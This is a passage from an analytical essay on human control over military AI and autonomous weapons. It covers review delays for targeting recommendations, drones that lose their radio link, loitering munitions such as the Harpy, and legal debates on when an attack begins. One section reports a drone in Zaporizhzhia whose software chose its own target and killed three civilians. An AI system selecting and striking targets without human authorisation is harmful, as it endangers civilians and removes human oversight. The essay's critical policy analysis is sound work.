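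For the upper limit, Viteznik cites research on combat identification in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Those delays made the information older without giving anyone more time to think, so they do not show that a ten-second review is too long. Old positions are a problem for a moving vehicle, but ten seconds make almost no difference for a building or a name on a list. Her example from combat is the Tornado shootdown, but the crew that fired had about a minute, and if a minute did not lead them to doubt the screen, five seconds hardly would have.

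The proposed pause would be easy to build into software and to verify from its logs, unlike a duty to exercise judgement. It would rule out systems that carry out their own recommendations immediately, and give a reviewer who already has doubts a moment to act on them.

But a minimum delay does not ensure that anyone pays attention. If ten recommendations appear together, their delays run at the same time, so after five seconds the operator can approve all ten, having spent half a second on each. A recommendation that waits in a queue for an hour also satisfies the rule, even if somebody glances at it for only one second. A stricter rule could require five seconds of a person's time for each target, one after another. Two people could still approve Maven's reported 1,000 recommendations an hour, because 1,000 five-second reviews take only 83 minutes of work. The officer who described Lavender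 spent 20 seconds on each name, four times the proposed minimum.

A delay does not give the reviewer more information either. Viteznik opens with an invented naval officer who sees a confidence score of 94 per cent and cannot find out what makes up the remaining six per cent. She would not learn this by looking at the same score for five more seconds. She would need to see which signals the software had matched to which ship, how old each piece of evidence was, and whether any of it contradicted the software's assessment. Amoroso and colleagues come closer to this when they call for training in scepticism and for interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions and present their output in a form people can interpret.

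By default, the five-second pause applies to decisions where time is not critical, when a commander can usually take minutes or hours. For such targets, limiting how many one analyst may approve in a shift would do more than a short delay. A maximum of 40 in eight hours would allow 12 minutes for each. An army could also require the analyst to open at least one recent source that the software did not produce. A current satellite image or the school's website would have been enough to identify the school in Minab.

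## Drones that lose their radio link: whether permission continues

Most small drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, as happens routinely in Ukraine. When the link is lost, software steers the drone over the last stretch, and even a person who chose the target carefully can no longer influence the strike or withdraw permission for it. How far that permission still reflects a human decision depends on whether the person chose one particular vehicle or only an area to search, and on how much can change before the drone hits.

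### The last kilometre

The pilot of a small explosive drone steers it by watching video from its camera, and jamming can cut off both the video and the pilot's commands. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters from Ukraine's Kharkiv region in November 2025 that both armies use software to deal with this. Once the pilot finds a target on the screen, the software locks onto its image, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if contact fails. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told them he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he thought would have been impossible without the software. If the link fails during such an approach, nobody can look more closely to confirm that the target is a tank.

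The military case for the software is strong. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. They reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so that a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since an army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But some of the people interviewed sell these systems, and "success" means a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a successful strike may still hit people nearby.

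In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. David Axe writes in Trench Art that these functions reached short-range drones on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026).

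A drone usually flies only a short distance alone. According to CSIS, software can recognise a target from about one kilometre away in combat and up to two in good conditions. In the ministry's September tests, each drone had to lock onto a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The table assumes that the drone flies at 100 km/h and loses its link at the moment of lock-on. It uses the invented village street from earlier, where six civilians an hour arrive at random.

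| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Chance that a civilian arrives before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 3.0% |
| 1 kilometre | 36 seconds | 5.8% |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 11% |

Even with a working link, the operator could not respond in time to an arrival in the last 10 seconds if the link and the operator together take 8 seconds, as in the earlier missile example, and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away. The chance of an arrival in those 10 seconds is 1.7 per cent. Jamming at 500 metres therefore removes only 8 seconds in which the operator could have responded to an arrival, while jamming at two kilometres removes just over a minute.

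During that time the operator cannot see an ambulance stop beside the target or a crew climb out with raised hands. Afterwards, the operator may not know what the drone hit unless another drone was watching. CSIS reports that people still decide whether to engage and can override the autonomous functions, but the override needs the link that the jamming cuts. The original choice of target therefore matters more, while the people who make it may have less practice. Operators can now learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, but learning to tell a military lorry from a civilian one on a grainy screen probably takes longer.

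### A chosen vehicle or a search

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to an operator. The Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line without designating a target. One drone's software selected a target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people.

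*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable software in the wreckage. The software specified which kinds of object the drone should attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in publicising it, and the words "most likely" indicate that they inferred the target.

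Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, was only partly right to conclude that "machines are making decisions to strike". People decided to send explosive drones to a petrol station in an inhabited city, and that may have been the worst decision. The deaths also followed from a miss, which could have happened even if an operator had picked the target. But an operator with a picture from the drone might have seen the people sheltering nearby.

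The Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio link. Other drones could start under a pilot's control and begin a search only when contact fails. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. He warns that a system error on a long unsupervised flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. If a drone starts searching when it loses contact, jamming both prevents recall and shifts the search from a person to software.

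Official statements do not always distinguish drones that complete a person's choice of target from drones that find their own. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, according to Pavlov and Hunder. In September 2026 its ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. Launching a drone that finds its own target satisfies the September wording, but hardly the earlier one. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that the ministry has also described long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, when software analyses the video to identify military equipment. That description fits both kinds of drone equally well.

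### Where the Red Cross draws the line

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, excludes weapons that merely lock onto "pre-defined targets" from its definition of an autonomous weapon. Its reason is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A pilot who selects one tank on a screen, by contrast, knows the target and knows the time and place to within a minute and a few hundred metres. The drone that finishes this attack resembles a guided missile, and a definition that covered it would also cover many weapons that armies have used for decades.

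This distinction works well as long as the drone keeps the selected object in view. But the attack may become unlawful even though the object is the same, for example if the tank's crew surrenders or the tank stops beside a bus. The drone would still be outside the definition. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. So the fact that a drone is outside the definition does not show that anybody controls the strike.

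The line is harder to apply when the drone loses sight of its target. Suppose the pilot selects a lorry travelling at 40 km/h, the link fails, and the lorry disappears behind a barn. After 5 seconds it could be anywhere within about 55 metres of where it vanished, and after 20 seconds anywhere within about 220 metres, an area 16 times as large. If the drone then attacks the first lorry it recognises, it may well hit the wrong one. Although the flight began with a human choice of a particular lorry, the drone is now using a target profile that any lorry in the area could match.

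Something similar seems to have happened to a Lancet-3, a Russian armed drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show whether the software lost track of the vehicle and missed, or mistook the debris for the vehicle. The ICRC would presumably call the first an inaccurate weapon. In the second case, the software applied force to an object that no person had selected, but it did so by mistake, and a malfunction does not make a guided weapon autonomous. It makes more sense to ask what the designers allow the software to do after it loses a target.

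Mex's account raises a milder version of the problem. He said that if he set a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the software, which its makers trained on images of cars and motorcycles, would adjust to the car by itself. He probably meant that the drone was still that far from the car when he set the point. If there is only one car on the road, he has chosen it, but if there are three, he has pointed at a group and the software determines which one the drone hits.

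A practical test would class a weapon as autonomous from the moment it can strike an object that no person has picked out. The ICRC says that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, when the system no longer needs a person to select and engage. For a drone that searches only after losing its link, enemy jamming could determine when that happens. The user therefore has to judge, before launch, every strike the search could produce, since there may be no later opportunity.

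Attackers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing another weapon. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in 2024 and early 2025 both sides had difficulties with machine learning and turned to making more fibre-optic drones. A pilot controls these through a thin cable, which radio jamming cannot affect but which limits their range. The duty to take feasible precautions covers the choice of weapon, so if a target near a village is within the cable's reach, using a drone that will probably lose its radio link is harder to justify.

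### Continue, wait, return or abort

Whoever sends out a drone should decide beforehand what it will do if it loses contact. Each possible default implies a view about whether the drone still has permission to strike.

| Default | Assumption about the permission | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It still holds, because nothing before impact would have changed the operator's mind | Lowest, since the strike usually goes ahead |
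| Wait | It is suspended, and a person can renew it when the link returns | Battery life, exposure to enemy fire, a target that may drive off |
| Return | It has ended, but the drone can serve again | The strike, and the danger of an armed drone coming home |
| Abort | It has ended for good | The strike and the drone |

When a drone loses its radio link, it is reasonable to assume that the pilot's permission to strike still holds if the target is a tank in an open field 18 seconds away. The assumption is much weaker if the target is a car entering a town. It makes no sense if the pilot has not yet selected a target, because the pilot has not given permission for any specific strike.

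Waiting for contact can be the worst choice if the drone attacks as soon as contact returns, because the information behind the attack is now older. The operator needs to see the target again and have time to act on what they see. Unlike a loitering munition, which often has permission before it finds a target, this drone already has a target and is waiting for permission. Small drones cannot wait long, so an enemy can keep jamming the link until the battery runs out.

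Returning saves the drone only if it can find its way without the link, and the people who receive it have to handle live explosives. If the drone aborts instead, it will still come down somewhere, so somebody should have chosen an empty place in advance, as with a diverted bomb.

If an army aborted every attack after a lost link and its success rate fell back to the old level, CSIS's figures imply that it would need five or six more drones for each hit on average. This is a rough upper limit, and the true difference is probably smaller, because the software also makes up for poor flying and that benefit would remain whenever the link held. A humanitarian argument against aborting is that one accurate strike may endanger fewer people than half a dozen failed drones that come down with explosives on board. This depends on what the failed drones would have hit, for which CSIS gives no figures.

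What a drone does by default when it loses its link should depend on whether the pilot has selected a target. Before then, the drone should return or abort. Afterward, continuing is defensible for a matter of seconds, provided that the object stays in view and the pilot had a clear picture of its surroundings shortly before the link was lost. If the drone loses the object, it should abort rather than look for another. These rules would prevent some strikes on real military targets, particularly moving ones that smoke or trees hide for a moment.

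### Devitt's advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" governing what an autonomous system may do during a specified period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. She has in mind situations where many systems act at once, where systems act too quickly for a person to follow, or where they act so slowly that nobody could stay attentive.

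Her model is based on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. A commander whose link has failed is in a comparable position, because he or she is entitled to make the decision but cannot make it when it is needed.

The value of the directive depends on the deliberation behind it. Devitt would have the commander simulate possible missions on a computer with legal advisers, technical and operational experts, decision scientists and simulation specialists. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people could judge each step. The commander remains personally responsible, and more senior commanders need to understand at least the main decision points. If somebody gives the commander misleading or incomplete information, the commander's signature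 loses much of its moral force, just as a patient's consent does when doctors leave out important facts.

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

- a general description of the system, including its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
- the legal and policy framework
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance of risk
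- who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to subordinates on the battlefield
- safety procedures
- rules for damaged equipment and its recovery
- records of the system's internal processes and surroundings, for later review

The document has no separate entries for an expiry time or for what the weapon should do by default if it loses contact. Both could come under the mission parameters, but they deserve more prominence because the document is written for the hours when nobody can reach the weapon.

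Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with a patient's condition and few conversations are detailed enough to anticipate those decisions. She advises armed forces to take this evidence seriously. But she replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a small set of functions, and that an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement.

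That reply helps with predictability, but the analogy has deeper problems. The directive has authority because the patient is deciding about their own body, whereas a commander is deciding about people in the target area who have not consented. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders do not put themselves at risk, and answers that they face legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those consequences give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not replace the consent of those who may be killed.

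Relatives and doctors apply a medical directive at the bedside, where they can see if the situation differs from anything the patient foresaw. A drone compares sensor data with the scenarios its directive describes, and no one is there to notice if the scenarios no longer fit. Unlike a hospital, a drone also faces an enemy who may try to deceive it. Devitt herself mentions cardboard cut-outs that could lead a sensor to report an enemy lorry with 95 per cent confidence.

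She argues that any autonomous weapon justified on other grounds ought to have a directive, not that a directive makes the weapon acceptable. This narrower proposal, which the analogy obscures, is sensible, and it would force someone to choose a default before take-off. It cannot satisfy the ICRC's requirement by itself, because advance instructions do not replace watching and intervening where feasible.

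### More freedom or less after contact fails

Devitt would define the permitted actions in advance. Hepworth and colleagues take delegation further. In a 2026 paper with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, they propose replacing control with command. They start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the execution to subordinates. They argue that control that depends on a continuous link is brittle, because an enemy will attack the link, and that delegated authority lets the machine keep working without it.

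They illustrate this with an invented rescue. A commander has to send a badly wounded soldier to surgery on an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, and to include a recommendation. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but a radio dead zone delays it. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives partway through.

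In this story the vehicle made a good choice. A wounded man gains nothing from waiting in a dead zone, and the detour is unlikely to harm anyone outside the mission. The same reasoning is troubling when applied to an attack. Suppose a drone may strike one lorry within a set area, loses its link and follows the lorry 7 per cent beyond the boundary because the commander plainly wanted it destroyed. A commander asked to approve a detour halfway through can still stop the vehicle, but one asked to approve a strike after the explosion can't undo the harm to the people it hit. If the limit lapses whenever the link fails, it also no longer constrains the drone in the situation for which the commander needed it.

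Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. In their comparison of military doctrines, mutual trust does not apply to machines at all, and disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within the commander's intent, applies only in some contexts. They rely on training, testing and shared controls to make up for this. They also maintain that a chain of human responsibility always leads to the deployment of such a weapon. This is a fair answer to the fear that nobody will be accountable, but an accountable commander may still have been unable to stop the strike.

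In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon's permissions should shrink at once when a condition they depend on fails, such as when the radio link is lost. They should return only under a rule that people have set in advance. He builds on US policy, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its constraints should end it or seek further input from an operator.

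If full permission returned as soon as the link came back or the picture cleared, even for a second, the weapon might switch back and forth between being allowed to attack and not, and an enemy could influence when it attacks by interfering intermittently. In the more original part of the proposal, Oktenli would therefore restore permission only after information that stays good for a time, confirmation from an independent source, a new decision by an operator, or some combination. Engineers use the same idea in thermostats, which switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not keep switching on and off around 20. Oktenli gives no universal threshold, because a defence against incoming missiles needs a different rule from an armed drone near civilians.

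He anticipates the objection that an enemy could then protect any place by jamming it. He replies that a weapon no longer permitted to attack can still navigate, follow the target, pass on information or return, and that some kinds of target could remain open to attack if several independent sensors agree. This reduces the safeguard's military disadvantage, but the enemy's tank still survives that attack, and if this happens often enough commanders will want to switch the safeguard off. They would have better reason to accept a missed attack in a town than over an empty field, so the rule could vary with the place.

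In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that a system should pause before a serious action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. The system could act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort. Without a link it cannot hand over the decision, so when a strike needs a person's authorisation, it can only hold or abort. He also writes that any action a system finishes before a person can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. That goes too far, since it would apply to an ordinary bullet. A pilot who selects a tank has authorised the strike on it, but losing the link puts in doubt how long that authorisation should last.

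A drone can detect when it has lost its link or its target, but permission also needs a time limit because the drone's sensors miss other changes, such as a crew surrendering inside a tank. If permission ended 20 seconds after the link failed, a drone flying at 100 km/h could finish an attack from 500 metres away, but not from a kilometre.

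## Loitering munitions: permission given hours before the strike

When a drone loses its link 500 metres from a tank, the operator's permission has to last another 18 seconds, but with a loitering munition it may have to last for hours. Loitering munitions are expendable armed drones that circle over an area until there is something to strike. With some of them, an operator watches the video and confirms each target, so the last human decision comes shortly before impact. Others select the target themselves, so the last human decision is to activate the munition, possibly before anyone knows whether the area contains a target. Lawyers disagree about whether a person can judge a strike that far ahead, and their answers depend largely on when they think the attack begins.

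### How the Harpy finds a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries builds the Harpy to destroy air defence radars. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it works, based on the manufacturer's account. Before launch, the crew programs the area in which the munition will circle. The munition flies there, searches for radar signals and compares each one with a stored library of known hostile air defence systems. When it confirms a match, it dives onto the transmitter and destroys it. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack.

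The Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch, according to a 2021 Brookings article by Kelsey Atherton that Sari quotes. The article contrasts the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A person directs the HARM, which has only a short flight to find its target. A crew can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is.

The table compares what the user of a Harpy knows with what an operator knows when the munition carries a camera, the link works, and the operator must confirm each strike.

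| | Harpy, at activation | Operator-confirmed munition, at confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any transmitter that matches the library, if there is one | One object on the screen |
| Time of strike | Any moment in the permitted period | Within about a minute |
| Place | Anywhere in the programmed area | A known position |
| People nearby | Whatever earlier reconnaissance showed | Whatever the camera shows now |

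A radar signature is a fairly good target profile, because civilians don't operate air defence radars. The ICRC counts military radars among the objects that are military by nature, along with tanks and warships. But a signature identifies a type of transmitter, not its owner, so if both armies use the same model, the munition could attack a radar on its own side. An enemy could also broadcast a copied signal from an empty van. The signal also carries no information about who is near the antenna.

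The munition aborts automatically only if the radar's crew switches the radar off. It does not abort if civilians walk past the radar. The people who launched it can call it off only if they have a link to it.

Requiring an operator to confirm the strike makes a munition less effective against radars that transmit only briefly. Suppose the dive takes 30 seconds and an operator needs 60 seconds to study the video. For the munition to reach it, the radar has to keep transmitting after the match for 30 seconds without confirmation, or 90 seconds with it. A radar crew that never transmits for more than a minute at a time would therefore escape the munition that waits for an operator, but not always the Harpy. A designer could reduce this disadvantage by letting the munition begin its dive at once and pull up unless the operator confirms within 20 seconds. The operator would have less time to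 think, but the munition would still not strike without confirmation.

### When an attack begins and ends

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence against the enemy, even a defensive one. Most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, so following them requires knowing when an attack starts. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a Geneva Academy briefing, discusses two answers for weapons whose violence comes long after the last human act.

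One interpretation, which might be called the selection reading, treats each selection of a target as a separate attack. It goes back to the drafters of the Protocol, who reportedly thought that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. They did not explain when danger becomes direct. If an autonomous weapon directly endangers an object only once it has selected or detected it, somebody must apply the targeting rules each time this happens. Brehm finds that this would leave "little to no room" for autonomous weapons. She does not think this refutes the reading, because a mobile weapon with many sensors and a broad target profile could endanger far more people than a mine.

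On the activation reading, one attack starts when somebody activates the weapon against the enemy, and it endangers everything that might match the target profile. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Brehm quotes, finds it natural to say that whoever launches such a weapon attacks all the targets it might strike. This reading makes the Harpy usable because a person can make the legal judgement at launch. However, that person may not know how many strikes will follow or what will be near each one. Brehm worries that the idea of an attack will keep expanding as weapons stay active for longer and over larger areas.

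Danger might also become direct at an intermediate point, when the system identifies something as a potential target. This is Sari's summary of a possibility that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examine in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For the Harpy, identification hardly differs from selection, because the weapon attacks as soon as it confirms a match. The difference would matter for a munition that finds five lorries, ranks them and strikes one, because all five would then have been under attack.

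It is just as hard to say when an attack ends. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they judge the military advantage from an attack "as a whole", and most commentators think such an attack can include a series of engagements. Brehm concludes that people must set limits in space and time for every attack, narrow enough for them to notice changed circumstances and adjust, and must keep control over it continuously or at least through frequent checks. She gives no maximum number of minutes or kilometres.

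Brehm gives the example of an autonomous weapon with a restricted range that operates for a limited period in an area of active fighting. If it attacks only objects with the shape and infrared signature of enemy tanks, its user can arguably presume that those objects are lawful targets. She considers this presumption weaker if the weapon covers a larger area, operates for longer or has a broader target profile, and weakest if the profile includes human shapes.

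Her demand for frequent checks is difficult to meet with a munition that has no link. A commander who wants to reconsider every 15 minutes needs either a link to stop the munition or a permission that expires after 15 minutes.

### One launch with four time limits

In a hypothetical case, a munition like the Harpy reaches its search area, a square 20 kilometres on each side, at 8.00 and becomes active. A reconnaissance drone has just seen a switched-off enemy radar on a lorry in a gravel pit at the centre of the square. A village with a clinic lies 7 kilometres from the pit, also inside the square.

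The lorry can drive at 40 km/h. The munition tests 200 signals an hour, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a harmless transmitter that the software mistakes for a hostile radar. The table shows how far the lorry could drive before the permission ends, and the chance of at least one false match in that time. The longest period represents a munition with more endurance than the Harpy, for which Atherton gives 2.5 hours.

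| Permission lasts | Distance the lorry could drive | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 2.0% |
| 2.5 hours | 100 km | 4.9% |
| 6 hours | 240 km | 11% |

Suppose the lorry drives to the village, parks beside the clinic and switches on its radar at 9.25. If the permission lasted ten minutes or an hour, it has already expired and the munition does not attack. If it lasts 2.5 hours or more, the munition dives at the lorry.

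On the selection reading, the attack begins at 9.25. At that moment somebody has to verify that the object is a hostile radar and judge whether the expected harm to people in the clinic would be excessive. This duty does not depend on how long the permission lasts, and it would also have applied to a strike at 8.05 on the empty gravel pit. If nobody has a link to the munition, nobody can make the judgement, so even the ten-minute permission fails the test. If there is a link, a longer permission mainly means an operator has to watch the screen for longer.

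On the activation reading, the attack began at 8.00, and the user had to consider what might happen from then on. The lorry needs ten and a half minutes to reach the village, so the user could just about rule out a strike there with a ten-minute permission. A strike beside the clinic was foreseeable with any of the longer permissions, and the user should have given one only if that strike, too, would have been lawful.

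The ten-minute permission depends heavily on when the drone last saw the lorry. If that had been at 7.40 instead of 8.00, the lorry could have been in the village before the munition started searching. The user therefore has to count the time from the last reliable information, not from activation.

Changing the boundary would protect the clinic better than shortening the permission. After 21 minutes the lorry could have reached even the corners of the square, so a time limit longer than that does not narrow down where the radar could be. If the planners exclude the village and a margin around it from the search area, a radar that drives there is safe from the munition, and so is the clinic. A permission of an hour or more may then be defensible.

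Even within the smaller area, a longer search raises the risk of a mistaken strike because the munition tests more harmless signals. The percentages in the table assume that no real radar appears first, since each munition can strike only once, and that errors are independent. In practice, errors will often repeat. If the software mistakes a particular ferry's radar for a hostile one, it will probably do so every time. The risk then depends on when the ferry comes into range, which a planner can check in the ferry timetable.

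### Every possible strike

The ICRC draws on both readings in the 2026 version of its position paper. It treats each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, but says that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. It reasons that the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activation because, by definition, nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated. It also cites treaty rules that apply from the moment somebody lays a mine.

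Users must therefore assess every strike that could occur anywhere in the area while the weapon is active, taking into account all relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. According to the ICRC, this is possible only under strict constraints. The task grows with the number of target types, the size of the area and the length of time the weapon is active, so the ICRC wants a treaty to limit all three.

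Each strike is a separate attack, so a user who launches ten munitions cannot excuse an excessive strike beside a clinic by pointing to nine harmless strikes in the desert. A user might try to make that excuse by treating the whole launch as a single attack.

The ICRC allows users to consider connected strikes together when they assess military advantage. For example, if a set of loitering weapons attacks radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defence system, the user may judge the advantage of destroying each radar in light of the whole operation. However, that operation must have defined limits.

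Commanders can use this to choose when the permission expires. If the munition in the invented case is there to protect aircraft that cross the area between 8.30 and 9.00, destroying the radar at 8.45 may save a crew. By 9.25 the aircraft have gone. The radar is still a military object, and destroying it may still be useful, but the planners weighed the risk to civilians against the benefit of protecting those aircraft. The permission should end at about 9.00, even if the munition could stay up for another hour and a half.

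### Whether judgement in advance is enough

Other lawyers are more confident that people can settle the legal questions before launch. Brehm reports that Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in their 2013 article "Out of the Loop", envisage an autonomous weapon whose algorithms can adjust its maximum level of civilian harm. They also consider algorithms that measure doubt precisely, though they concede that the law expresses doubt in terms of human reasonableness. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari quotes, accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, but says they must define the parameters under which the weapon attacks and make sure it has the information to apply them.

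Sassòli's condition about information is hard for the Harpy to meet. The weapon can apply a limit on doubt, for example by ignoring any signal that matches the library with less than 95 per cent confidence, but not a limit on civilian harm, because radar signals do not show how many people are near the transmitter.

A planner who gives a loitering munition permission to strike hours in advance has to judge the risk to civilians from the place where it will search. In a remote desert, or a stretch of sea without civilian traffic, the planner can reasonably expect almost no civilian harm wherever and whenever the munition strikes. If the permission also has a short time limit and a fixed boundary, little is left to judge at the moment of the strike. This is probably the strongest case for letting an autonomous weapon search without supervision. The planner still needs recent evidence that the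 place is empty, since herders cross deserts and fishing boats do not always keep to their usual routes.

Some air defence radars stand in remote places to give early warning, but others protect airfields, ports, power stations and capital cities, where people live and work nearby. The argument from remote areas therefore covers only some of the radars the Harpy was built to attack.

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reject settling the final decision in advance. As Brehm summarises their argument, nobody can determine beforehand what will be reasonable or feasible in a given situation, so the law requires attackers to remain able to adjust. They conclude that it is unlawful to leave the last decision to a program that nobody can alter in time. Brehm adds that this does not outlaw cruise missiles, provided that people sufficiently limit the time and space in which a missile flies by itself.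 This qualification makes their position less absolute, because a Harpy with a ten-minute permission over a small area could have less freedom in time and space than a cruise missile on a long flight, although the cruise missile's user has still chosen the target.

Peter Margulies proposes a compromise he calls "dynamic diligence". Brehm reports that Margulies would limit how long and how far the weapon operates independently, and have people assess it often and adjust it where necessary, without requiring them to authorise each target. This suits munitions with a link better than those without one, and it takes much less of an operator's time than confirming every strike.

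### Sari's objection

Sari argues that the ICRC asks people to do something impossible. The Protocol's duty to verify covers "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as the specific object that the weapon will hit. A person can know that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally, and confirming that it is the object the weapon is about to hit. With the Harpy, people complete the legal classification before launch, when they define hostile radars as the target and set the certainty required for a match. The munition carries out the other three tasks, at least in part. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verification at activation, because there is no specific object to verify yet.

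Sari rejects the view that only humans may make legal assessments. He says it implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The Protocol addresses people, but he finds nothing in it that prevents them from using a machine to carry out their duty. A munition that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low applies the rule that an object is treated as civilian when its status is in doubt. Where people can feasibly verify a target better than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. But they may leave the task to a capable machine if their involvement would destroy nearly all the military advantage and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

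Sari is persuasive about the wording, and case law supports him. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined who the targets were in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. A user who argues only that "everything in this square is military" would face the same difficulty.

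The ICRC nevertheless has a better answer than Sari acknowledges. If a user has checked every object in the area that could match the profile, the user has checked whichever one the munition selects, even without knowing in advance which one that will be. This answer works in the invented case as long as the radar in the gravel pit is the only possible match. It fails if the crew launches the munition without knowing what is in the area, and being able to do so is one of the Harpy's selling points. The disagreement then depends more on how much the user knows about the area than on who may make legal judgements.

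Proportionality is a greater problem for Sari's own position. He argues that this rule, too, applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target, because nobody can compare harm and advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. Sari gives attackers three options:

- send the sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, which slows the attack
- leave the judgement to the weapon, which current AI cannot do well enough
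- program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful

A munition that senses only radar signals can do none of the three, because it has no data about civilians to send, judge or react to. By Sari's reasoning, its user cannot complete the proportionality assessment before launch, and neither the user nor the munition can complete it afterwards. Unless somebody watches the area by other means, the Harpy would be lawful only where there are no civilians or civilian objects to harm. This is close to the ICRC's conclusion, although Sari starts from the opposite view of what machines may do.

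Sari considers the Harpy's share of the verification modest for two reasons. The signal it detects is the feature that makes the object a target, and it strikes as soon as the target is confirmed, so it does not have to track the target over time. The second reason is slightly overstated, because the dive takes time, which is why there is an automatic abort. But a radar that is still transmitting is almost certainly the same radar, so the identification remains valid even if the surroundings change.

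Sari models his other example on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets by comparing camera images with features it has learned. In normal use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. According to the manufacturer, users decide under their own rules whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air defences and artillery, ranks what it finds and follows the chosen object until impact. The shape of a gun is a less direct sign of a military target than a hostile radar signal, because a crane or a farm machine may look similar from the air. The same 2.5-hour permission would therefore leave more to the software than it does with the Harpy.

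In the SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac distinguish two ways of understanding IHL that help to explain why Sari and the ICRC disagree. If the law governs only effects, armed forces may combine humans and machines however they like, provided that the expected and actual effects are lawful. If it also requires human judgement, people must do some tasks even when a machine would do them equally well. Sari is closer to the first view and the ICRC holds the second. Better sensors could settle many of their practical differences, but not whether the law requires human judgement.

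### Duties that continue after activation

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that people can decide to use force further in advance with an autonomous weapon than with a traditional one, because the autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings. These early decisions rest on assumptions about what the situation will be. According to Sari, they leave open how early people may make the legal assessments, how long these stay valid, and whether anybody has to update them once the weapon is active.

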